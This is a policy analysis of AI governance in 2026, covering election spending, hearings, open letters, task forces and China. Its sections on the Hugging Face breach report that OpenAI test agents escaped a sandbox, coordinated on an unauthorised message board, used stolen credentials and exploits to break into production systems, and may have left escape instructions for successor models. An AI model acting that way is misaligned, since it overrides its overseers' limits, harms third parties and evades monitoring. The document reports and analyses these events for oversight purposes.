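Super PACs, political groups that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on US federal elections, give the industry another way to influence legislators. The largest AI network, Leading the Future, has raised $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Benjamin Horowitz, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Its rival, Public First Action, has raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. The two sides disagree mainly about who should regulate AI. According to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026), OpenAI wants regulation only at the federal level, while Anthropic wants stricter rules and supports state laws such as New York's and California's. Both companies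 stress the groups are independent of them.

Not all of the industry is paying to keep safety off the agenda. By 20 October 2026, Leading the Future had spent about $34 million on federal candidates, and groups favouring stronger safeguards had spent about $39 million, according to CNBC figures in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. PaidForPolitics, cited in UA.News' *Independent groups spent $3.1 billion on US congressional elections* (2026), puts the safeguard groups' spending at about $25.6 million, perhaps because it counts fewer groups.

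The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who wrote an AI safety law and ran for Congress. Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent $8.3 million against him, and a committee backed by Anthropic spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost the primary, 39% to 35%.

In November, Leading the Future lost most of the competitive races it had entered. However, it had spent most of its money on candidates who were already likely to win, according to WIRED reporting cited in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. Its win rate is therefore a poor measure of its influence. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, told WIRED that Leading the Future was trying to intimidate lawmakers into avoiding AI safety. If that worked, lawmakers would hold back bills they might otherwise have introduced, and election results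 would not show it.

Polls differ on how much voters care about AI. In exit polls, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their decision. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) concluded from pre-election polls that people were wary of AI but did not rank it high among the issues deciding their vote. The exit polls combined AI with data centres, which many voters associate with electricity bills, so the 56% is weak evidence of concern about more capable systems. On a more relevant question, CNBC's survey found that 52% of registered voters wanted companies to pause advanced AI development until Congress passes rules, while 32% wanted them to continue.

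### Donors, fellows and campaigners

Philanthropists pay for much of the expertise that officials receive. Gifts help fund the RAND unit that runs the "Day After AGI" exercises, and the Future of Life Institute paid for the Capitol roundtable. Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy, a foundation worried about catastrophic risks from AI, was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid the salaries of AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies.

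A fellow who drafts a senator's questions or suggests witnesses has access that lobbyists lack. Critics say this could let one foundation's priorities enter government without a vote. But the roundtable participants thought the government lacked technical capacity, and an office with no AI specialist will rely on whoever contacts it, often a company. The companies' lobbying totals include none of this spending, so they understate how much money goes into informing officials about AI.

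Campaigners try to turn briefings into public commitments. The Guardian reported that by December 2025 more than 100 parliamentarians in Britain had backed a call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. The campaign group ControlAI coordinated the call. Signing is easy for a legislator, but the signatures give campaigners a list of people to ask for a debate or an amendment.

### The Hugging Face breach

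*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes OpenAI's account of how its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in a sandbox, a computing environment with no intended internet access. The agents found an unknown vulnerability, got online, and used stolen credentials and further exploits to enter Hugging Face's production systems.

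Hugging Face contained the intrusion on 13 July, two days after it began, according to the security company Rescana. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the whole attack (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026). It had already reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know who was responsible. On 21 July OpenAI admitted that the agents were its own (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). On 29 July it said that the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research would examine the agents' behaviour (OpenAI, 2026).

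A day later, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* (Branch, 2026) called for an investigation, but the Senate inquiries began only in September. On 9 September Josh Hawley, the Republican chair of a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, sent OpenAI 16 questions and demanded documents by 1 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents*. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wrote separately about reports that the agents had used public websites to coordinate. Another Democrat, Chris Van Hollen, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies enough information to assess its models, according to AP's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026).

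Hawley opened his investigation seven weeks after OpenAI's admission but only two weeks after METR published its assessment, on 26 August. That independent assessment, with its figures, probably did as much to start the Senate's inquiry as the breach itself. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) reports METR's findings that more than 1,200 agents that should have worked separately had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Hawley cited these findings and also accused OpenAI of knowing that the agents were misbehaving and letting the tests continue. METR had not determined when OpenAI found out, and its three visiting researchers (one of them from Redwood) had spent only six days at the company.

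The breach was one of several possible causes. In the same week as Hawley's letter, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned over what he considered irresponsible development, and AP reported that lawmakers seemed to be responding to his resignation as well. By then, Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed breaches by their own agents.

Several important government actions came before the breach, so it can't explain them. In April Anthropic announced that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had survived in widely used software for nearly two decades. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), this pushed the Trump administration into acting as a gatekeeper for new models. Nolan reports that export controls had already forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks, and that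 officials' concerns had delayed the full release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

The Senate inquiries clearly responded to the breach, since all three senators asked about it or its aftermath. It is less clear whether the breach prompted Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence. He announced the bill in the same week, but gave the broader reason that company leaders admit that they do not fully understand the technology and that it is escaping their control.

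### An open letter from inside the companies

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's admission, employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list from that day, has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, later gave the total as 1,324.

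In 2026, critics of AI companies and many of the companies' leaders signed the same open letter. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute had called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, but companies carried on. Another earlier letter, about safety, had 13 signatories, all current or former AI company employees, and asked for protection for people who criticised their employers, according to The Hill.

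The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Their concern, also raised in the Capitol briefing paper, was that AI systems may soon design their own successors. They argued that no company or country could reasonably slow down alone, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

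In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz attributes the number of signatures to this careful wording. People could sign without agreeing on how bad the risks were or whether the time had come to act, and "pacing" is a less loaded word than "pause". Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who considers superintelligence an extreme danger, complained that the wording still played down the threat. The wording also gives officials little to work from, because the signatories did not say what the tools were, who would control them or what should trigger their use.

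Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the language. Axios reported that he had already discussed the need to slow development with White House officials. The letter therefore looks more like a joint request from companies and staff than an employee revolt. The breach probably helped attract signatures, but it is unclear whether it prompted the letter, because Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause in June and some of the drafting may have come before OpenAI's admission.

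The leading AI companies would benefit from rules that bind their competitors. Lindsay argued in 2025 that the safety regulation AI firms ask for would make it harder for newcomers to compete, though a real slowdown would also cost the leading companies money. The letter's claim to speak for the industry is open to more doubt, because few employees signed it. Mowshowitz quotes a calculation, based on LinkedIn employee numbers, that about 10% of Anthropic's staff signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. Senior researchers were much better represented, and those who didn't sign may have disagreed, been cautious or just not seen the letter.

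In a letter of 4 September on the New York State Assembly (2026) website, the sponsors of three state AI safety laws told the companies to work together, writing that coordinated efforts to pace development were "likely the only mechanisms" that could prevent a catastrophe. The employees, however, had asked the government to act because companies could not pace development by themselves, partly because competition law limits what rivals may agree. The White House accord later that month gave neither group what it wanted, since its voluntary commitments on controls and audits create no international means of slowing development.

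### The race with China

In the United States, proposals to slow AI development are usually met with the argument that China would take the lead. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, acted on this fear by recommending that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to race to AGI and acquire it. The executive branch would sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon would give AI equipment a high priority in supply. The commission cannot spend money or make law, but its proposal gave legislators a familiar model for a new technology and made AGI sound like a project with a known end point.

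Vandenbroeck argues in an online essay that a policy of reaching AGI first has no clear end point, because researchers cannot agree on what AGI is. The atomic bomb either exploded or it didn't, but a government could declare victory or defeat in a race to AGI at almost any stage.

The rival's reaction is another problem. *Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says the belief that the first to reach AGI could gain a permanent advantage has led to calls for a Manhattan Project and for military pre-emption to stop anyone from reaching it. These two ideas reinforce each other. If Washington announces that AGI will bring permanent dominance, Beijing has a reason to sabotage the programme, and a race could in this way start the early conflict that Mitre feared.

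The proposal also assumes that China is running the same race, which speakers at the Capitol roundtable doubted. Supporters can reply that Chinese intentions may change and that being behind in AI is dangerous well before AGI. The second point is stronger than it was in 2024, because a country with a model like Claude Mythos could find security flaws in an adversary's software that the adversary doesn't know about.

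That is a good argument for staying ahead in particular abilities, especially in cyber security, but doing so does not require a single national project. The Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, convened a commission on AI that also wants the United States to keep its lead. The commission gives equal priority to getting AI into use, and considers building frontier models alone insufficient. A legislator could support the whole plan without believing that AGI is close.

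### Whether AGI gets too much attention

Critics of the race often add that officials take AGI more seriously than the people who understand it do. Internet Governance Project (2024) argued that the "myth" of an all-powerful AGI takes resources away from present risks. Salvaggio made the charge about officials directly in March 2025, relying mainly on a survey of 475 AI researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. In that survey, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

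The survey does not fully support Salvaggio's headline. The question was about a method, and respondents who doubted that more data and computing power would be enough to reach AGI could still have expected it within a few years by another route. He also cites the 77% who would prioritize designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly. That is an opinion about what to build, and someone who holds it might well want governments to prepare for AGI because others are pursuing it.

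The evidence for the other half of the charge, which concerns policymakers, is thinner. Salvaggio criticizes an interview in which Ben Buchanan, President Biden's former AI adviser, and the journalist Ezra Klein move between several definitions of AGI. The interview is a good example of loose talk, but it does not show how officials divide their time. AP's account of Congress counts against the charge. In 2024, a bipartisan group of senators proposed spending at least $32 billion on AI and safeguards, and Congress has done little to follow up.

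Newer forecasts give some support to those who think AGI is distant. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the median expert saw an 80% chance of AGI existing before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction). The definition was demanding, requiring a system to beat a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. However, the institute has warned that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

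Capability results since the 2025 survey make complacency harder to defend. Anthropic says that Claude now writes more than 80% of the company's code, though outsiders cannot easily check that figure. The breach is better evidence, because the victim detected it and independent researchers examined the records. Neither result amounts to AGI, but both concern abilities that officials would want to know about. A government that waited for researchers to agree that AGI was near would have missed them.

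This is close to the reply that uncertainty itself justifies planning. The CNAS article says that nobody knows whether AGI is possible, but that policymakers must still guard against the worst outcomes. Seth Lazar and Alex Pascal give a more democratic version of the reply in their Harvard policy brief, *AGI and Democracy*. They argue that developers are openly trying to build AGI and expect to succeed in two to five years, so if the public waits for certainty, it may lose its chance to influence decisions about AGI, including whether anyone should pursue it at all.

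The argument from uncertainty supports cheap precautions, such as contingency plans and staff who can test models, but it is a poor case for a Manhattan Project because it is also uncertain whether the money would achieve anything. It also doesn't show how many hours an official should take from other work. That decision requires comparing AGI with other problems, and the probabilities matter in that comparison.

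*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, is the best-developed alternative. They argue that building useful products takes longer than improving AI methods, and that getting organisations to adopt those products takes longer still. In their view, laboratories can therefore improve models quickly while the economy changes over decades. They call AI normal but still think it can cause harm, and they want governments to build resilience against many kinds of failure. They distrust drastic measures based on forecasts of superintelligence because such measures could concentrate power and make society less resilient.

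Lindsay, who puts the chance of AGI in the near future at about zero, lists the military problems that this approach would bring to attention. Officers may trust automated systems too much, commanders may start wars because they overestimate what AI will do for them, and armed forces may spend money on AI that they should have spent on people. A crisis exercise about escaped AI agents will not give officials practice with any of these problems. It also helps officials that armed forces can study these problems now, with the systems they already have.

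The Hugging Face breach fits the "normal technology" view better than it might seem. Hundreds of cooperating agents are new and alarming, but Branch blames ordinary decisions by OpenAI, which chose to build a system with these abilities, chose the test and its objectives, and intentionally left safeguards off. If he is right, the Senate will learn more from the records Hawley demanded of how the company handled misbehaving agents than from another estimate of when AGI will arrive.

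## How legislatures and civilian executives take up the subject

Hawley asked OpenAI for its records in a letter, which has no legal force. If the company refused, he would need a subpoena, which is an order to testify or hand over documents, and which Congress can enforce through the courts. Congressional committees can issue subpoenas, but normally only when the chair or a majority wants to. Rules like this affect who discusses advanced AI in a legislature, which questions they discuss, and whether anyone has to answer.

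### Who decides what a hearing is about

The chair of a US congressional committee or subcommittee picks a hearing's title, date and most of its witnesses, though the minority party usually gets at least one. Witnesses then write their testimony to fit the title. *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026) gives the transcript of a typical hearing, held on 4 June. Andy Ogles, the Republican chair, announced the subjects: models that find flaws in software, AI agents, AI coding tools and the spread of Chinese models. Three of the four witnesses came from technology companies or the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and the fourth came from a digital-rights group. The subjects were urgent, but they all concerned existing technology, so a witness who wanted to discuss AGI would have had to change the subject.

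Members of the minority party can do little more than write letters. In August, House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 questions, including whether one of its models had left instructions to help the next one escape its constraints. They also wanted the heads of AI companies to testify under oath, but only the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, could arrange that, according to *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026). Witnesses can easily decline even a chair's invitation, as Sam Altman did when Hawley invited him to a hearing on 30 September, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026).

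Five sessions from 2026 give an idea of what Congress discusses:

| Date | Body | Title | Main matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 January | House research and technology subcommittee | "Advancing America's AI Action Plan" | State AI laws, federal use of the Grok chatbot |
| April | House Oversight subcommittee (roundtable) | "Artificial Intelligence and American Power" | Current uses, then fears of catastrophe |
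| 4 June | House cybersecurity subcommittee | "The AI Security Landscape" | The newest models and their hacking ability |
| 30 September | Senate disaster management subcommittee | "Rogue AI" | The Hugging Face breach, then more capable successors |
| 1 December | House research and technology subcommittee | "Innovation at Work" | Benefits of AI already in use |

The same House subcommittee held the first and last of these. Its January witness was Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Lima-Strong's *OSTP Director Kratsios Testifies on Trump AI Action Plan* (2026) lists arguments about existing products and laws as the hearing's key moments. The December session, announced in the House Science Committee's *Research and Technology Subcommittee Hearing* (2026), was about how AI is "improving American lives". Jay Obernolte, who chaired the January hearing, also co-wrote a bill on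 the most advanced models, so a chair's interest in future systems does not necessarily show in the hearings.

None of the five titles mentions AGI or superintelligence, although two of the sessions discussed the subject, so counting hearings by title would miss much of the discussion. Counting words in transcripts can overcount it since Trump's order of 29 September, because an official who says "super intelligence" may now mean ordinary software such as a spam filter. The clearest cases are those in which a witness raised the subject explicitly, as Mitre did in the Senate in March 2025. Three months later Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, warned about superintelligence before a House committee on competition with China.

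### Roundtables and closed briefings

Beall returned in April 2026 for the Oversight subcommittee's roundtable, a less formal session. According to AP's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), members raised worries that included chatbots handling sensitive government data, sexual deepfakes and military AI that might refuse orders on moral grounds. Eric Burlison, a Republican, asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms. Eli Crane, another Republican and a former Navy SEAL, asked whether the AI race meant that "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Maxwell Frost, the senior Democrat, said he had no faith that Congress would adopt sensible safeguards.

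A session like this helps show what legislators worry about when nobody has narrowed the agenda, but it is poorly suited to settling anything because each member can leave focused on a different problem.

In closed briefings, members can ask elementary questions off camera, and companies can describe weaknesses they would not want attackers to hear about. Ogles said his committee had held roundtables, hearings and briefings with the country's leading AI laboratories and cybersecurity firms. Sanders invited lawmakers to a private briefing on AI risks in September. Outsiders cannot compare what members heard in closed meetings, which is a particular problem if companies do most of the briefing.

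Members may pay more attention to something they find for themselves. In Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, Sam Silverman, a policy adviser, describes Coxon's resignation message as the first time most politicians had heard from an AI researcher. There had already been more than a year of testimony about AGI, but a subcommittee has only a small fraction of Congress's 535 voting members, and members of other committees have little reason to watch.

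After the midterm elections, more than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the caucus plans to act as a rapid-response group when an AI system malfunctions, using its members' contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to work out what happened. Players in RAND's crisis exercises wanted the same kind of quick technical analysis. The caucus cannot send a bill to the floor. It also cannot summon witnesses, so it would presumably depend on what the company involved was willing to tell it.

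### The "Rogue AI" hearing

An inquiry can go deeper than a hearing because investigators request documents and can return to the same questions later. Hawley had good reason to want documents, since METR examined mainly the agents' activity from 7 to 13 July. MeriTalk reports that agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and that the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure continued after 13 July. METR's researchers also could not question the unreleased model involved in 95% of the attack activity.

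Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster who now runs the research group AI Futures Project, testified at the hearing on 30 September. He said that companies that automated AI research would have swarms hundreds of times larger than the one behind the breach, and would have to rely on other AI systems to explain what was happening. He puts the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at about 50% (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). He asked for much more transparency, and for companies to shift computing power away from AI research. He says this research uses about half of the computing power at OpenAI and Anthropic, and he suggested 10% as an example.

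The 50% figure is one forecaster's guess, so senators would be unwise to base a law on the date. His second request depends on the first, because no government can enforce a cap on research computing unless it can see how a company uses its computers.

Hawley preferred liability, arguing that a company should pay for damage its AI causes, as the maker of any other faulty product would. This has an advantage over most proposals for advanced AI, because legislators don't need to predict which systems will be dangerous. But damages are awarded only after the harm, which must be traced to a company that can pay. Kokotajlo worried about AI systems that hide what they are doing until it is too late. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that existing law might offer some remedies. The day before, a legal advocacy group had sued OpenAI, asking a California court to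 bar its agents from entering other people's computers without permission.

METR's president, Chris Painter, asked for more public information about capabilities, safeguards and incidents. Several senators supported him, but the hearing ended without agreement on next steps (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

### From testimony to a bill

Legislators often introduce a bill before they hear testimony on the subject, though testimony can also give them the idea for one. A year before the hearing, Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal had introduced a bill that would require developers of the most advanced systems to submit them to a testing programme at the Department of Energy. The hearing was at least partly a chance for them to build support for it.

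Any member of Congress can introduce a bill. A committee chair then decides whether to give it a markup, the session in which members amend it and vote on it, and few AI bills get one. Both chambers have to pass the same text, and the president can veto it.

On 23 September, Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed banning superintelligence and creating a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is reworking the FRONTIER Act, the bill she wrote with Obernolte, who has not yet accepted her changes. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that her new version would require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement, which is unusually close to Kokotajlo's concern. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing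 AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes other proposals, including continuous independent evaluation, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch" that would let certain companies stop their own systems.

Most of these measures would apply to frontier models now on sale or in testing as well as to their successors. The main exception is the proposed ban, which would prohibit something that does not exist yet, so its sponsors have to define what they are banning before anyone can tell when a developer has broken the law.

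Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They will need four Republican senators to pass most bills, because the Senate usually requires 60 votes to end debate. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate if everyone votes. Hawley's position suggests that some Republicans could be persuaded, but eleven senators would be hard to persuade given Trump's view that regulation must not hold the AI industry back.

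Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told AP that Democrats might do better to build on the White House's legislative framework of March 2026. That framework deals with children, electricity prices, intellectual property, censorship and education, so a bill that followed it closely could pass without mentioning advanced AI. Congress acts more easily on present concerns like these. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill covering, among other things, the cost of electricity for data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

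Congress also has to decide which of its committees should deal with AI. The Center for American Progress's *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* calls for one temporary committee from both chambers to take up automated AI research. A joint committee would keep a single question from being split among the homeland security, science and commerce committees. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next Speaker, has not ruled out a special AI panel, but some incoming committee chairs are lobbying against one because they would lose influence over the subject. Past working groups have produced only road maps and basic proposals, which gives some reason to doubt that another committee would be enough.

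### New York, London and Brussels

The New York City Council obtained company testimony that the Senate had not. Senior representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta testified under oath before the council on 5 October, according to dpa-AFX's *AI Researchers Warn Of Catastrophic Risks During New York City Council Hearing* (2026). Kokotajlo, who had testified to the Senate five days earlier, also appeared, alongside Coxon and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind. The discussion covered future systems. Turner warned that the United States might be "racing to build" its own adversary, and council officials pressed the companies on whether they could put numbers on the risk of a catastrophe.

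SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, received a subpoena but did not attend. The council would normally have to ask a court to enforce the subpoena. A city can set rules for its own agencies and businesses, but it has little power over how a Californian laboratory trains a model. The sworn answers may be the most useful result, because senators, state legislators and lawyers can quote them.

The British Parliament relies more on written inquiries. A select committee chooses a subject, invites evidence from anyone, questions witnesses and publishes recommendations, and by convention the government replies within two months. The committee can summon people and papers but has little power to punish those who refuse. In 2023 the Commons science committee listed a possible threat to human existence among twelve challenges for AI governance. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights instead asked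 about privacy, discrimination and remedies for people whose rights AI had infringed, which mainly concern systems in use. In September 2026 it called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator.

Both could matter a good deal for advanced AI, because a regulator created to address today's discrimination could later gain powers over more capable models. The committee cannot make ministers introduce the bill, but they must reply and state a position. Congress has no equivalent, and an American agency can leave a witness's recommendations unanswered indefinitely.

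In the European Union, the Commission is both the executive and the body that proposes laws. The European Parliament can ask the Commission for a proposal, and can amend or reject what the Commission proposes. Parliament has no real subpoena power over companies. After Amazon declined to attend sessions about its warehouses, Parliament withdrew the entry badges of Amazon's lobbyists in February 2024.

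The Commission has much stronger powers over developers than any of these bodies do. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations is presumed to carry "systemic risk", and its developer must assess and reduce that risk. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate such models itself and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The threshold lets the law cover future models without anyone deciding whether they are AGI, but it is a crude measure because better methods can produce a more capable model with less computing.

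European officials can be as loose in their predictions about AI as American ones. In May 2025 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, told a budget conference that AI was expected to approach human reasoning in 2026, rather than around 2050, as once thought. A group of scientists later asked her to retract the remark, complaining that it relied on claims by the heads of AI companies.

### The White House accord and the change of name

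The US executive has chosen voluntary commitments so far. In the one-page White House accord of 29 September, Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI promised "four layers of controls and audits". According to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, these include internal evaluations, audits by an outside firm and reviews by each company's board. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

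Trump called the accord "morally binding". Blumenthal replied at the Senate hearing a day later that companies could simply stop being morally bound. He is right, but a public promise may still be useful, because a company that breaks one gives legislators an argument for legal requirements. The larger weakness is that each company apparently chooses its own auditor and the findings go to its own board. Scott Kupor, director of the government's personnel office, suggested a stronger arrangement in an interview reported by MeriTalk. He said outside auditors could report to boards while officials kept the power to check compliance and take enforcement action, which the accord itself would not give them.

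On the same day, Trump ordered agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", a week after complaining at the United Nations that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. The order covers correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents. Under the full text, published in Hindustan Times, the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old term in any applicable setting. Agencies do not have to rewrite existing regulations or contracts.

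Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* warns that federal wording may diverge from international standards, state laws and companies' compliance programmes, which all still refer to AI. The wording also complicates the politics, because Sanders wants to ban superintelligence while the president has signed an accord on "Super Intelligence" with the companies trying to build it. The science adviser's proposed legal definition was due by 28 November. If Congress adopted a definition that covered all AI, a bill aimed at superintelligence in the older sense would need another name for it.

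### The Super Intelligence Force

Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October. The three vice chairs are Kupor, Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

The Force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), published by the news site Semafor. That started a 120-day period for the Force to report to the president, so its report should be due around 12 February 2027. Members also commissioned a separate report from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts. The panel will examine cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and technologies with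 both civilian and military uses; and "model control and accountability". The last area is the closest to the loss of control that RAND's players rehearsed.

Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* uses media reports to describe the Force's charter. The Force must report on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible consequences of excessive regulation. The charter also proposes examining whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about breaches, hacking and attempts to bypass safeguards. Former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and Trump's previous AI adviser, David Sacks, are outside participants.

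Work has begun on at least two parts of this. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the accord, and Michael is building a system for laboratories to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). In the week of the first meeting, the four leaders warned companies that "delayed notification" and a failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated". They did not discuss new laws or rules at that meeting.

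When the Force met again on 12 November, it discussed how to get banks, energy suppliers and emergency services to report AI-powered cyberattacks without fear of legal consequences. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reported that Michael described progress on national reporting standards for AI developers. The leaders have reassured the likely victims of an attack but threatened the developers, whom the Federation of American Scientists had suggested reassuring too. Threats may work better on a company that has already delayed a disclosure, but they also give an employee who notices something odd a reason to describe it as minor. To know which effect is stronger, the government would have to compare the number of reports with what independent researchers find.

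Despite its name, the Force has mostly discussed attacks that existing systems can carry out. It is an advisory body, and no published account of its charter mentions a power to compel companies to do anything. Its leaders do have powers through their other jobs. Ferguson's commission, for instance, can demand information from businesses and sue them for deceiving consumers. Trahan's complaint that the Force lacks a durable strategy backed by Congress is fair, because a president can abolish a task force as easily as he created it.

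The Justice Department's own Super Intelligence Task Force has more direct authority. It coordinates criminal and civil cases involving AI and is the department's main contact with Clayton's group, according to MeriTalk's *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Enforcement Task Force*. The founding memorandum covers misuse by foreign states, criminal organisations and lawbreaking companies or individuals. It also asks for advice on legislation that avoids "burdensome regulation", as National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* notes. Prosecutors need an existing offence, so the task force deals with past conduct and can do little about a system a company is still planning.

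### China's study sessions and advisers

In China the most senior discussions take place inside the Communist Party, and outsiders learn about them from official summaries. The Politburo, the party's top group of about two dozen officials, holds regular study sessions at which a specialist lectures, members discuss the subject and Xi Jinping gives a speech. The computer scientist Gao Wen lectured at a session on AI in October 2018, and Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University lectured at another in April 2025.

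Xi said in 2025 that AI brought unprecedented opportunities as well as risks, according to the summary published by Xinhua, the state news agency. He called for laws, ethical guidelines and systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks and respond to emergencies. Most of the summary was about chips, software, talent and the use of AI in industry. This fits what speakers at the Capitol roundtable said about China's emphasis on adoption.

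The party's leaders have also mentioned more general systems. According to the summary of an April 2023 meeting, the Politburo called for attention to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng* and to preventing risks. Translators often render the phrase as "artificial general intelligence", but it can also mean general-purpose AI, the broad category that includes today's chatbots. An American official who reads only the English could easily mistake an industrial policy for a decision to race to AGI. RAND's Two Moonshots exercise opened with a report of that kind of decision.

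Expert advice also reaches the Chinese government through committees. In 2019 the Ministry of Science and Technology set up a committee on AI governance led by Xue Lan, a public policy scholar at Tsinghua University. The committee, which can only advise, published principles that included keeping AI safe and controllable. The national legislature passes laws that the leadership has already approved in outline. Its standing committee added AI provisions to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025.

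The Politburo can turn a discussion into instructions for every ministry without having to win a public vote, so an expert who persuades it achieves far more than a witness who persuades Hawley's subcommittee. It is much harder to tell whether an expert has persuaded the Politburo, because Xinhua does not publish the full lectures or the members' questions. A summary that does not mention superintelligence is weak evidence that nobody in the room brought it up.

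## How defence departments plan for more capable AI

Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, chaired the Senate subcommittee that heard Jim Mitre's warnings about AGI in March 2025. On 31 July he introduced *S. 2604* (2025), a bill requiring the Pentagon to form an Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee. By the end of the year Congress had made most of it law as Section 1535 of the annual defence act, which renamed the committee and did not define AGI. Outsiders can trace this idea from a senator's draft to a binding order on the Pentagon, which is rarely possible with ideas about advanced AI. It is much harder for them to find out whether the Pentagon has carried out the order.

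### From bill to law

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) sets policy for the armed forces and authorises their programmes. Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades, and neither party wants to be blamed for missing a year. Members therefore treat the act as "must-pass" and try to attach proposals that might otherwise never get a vote. In *The NDAA*, a commentary for the think tank Institute for Law and AI, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) counted nearly two dozen AI provisions in the fiscal 2026 act.

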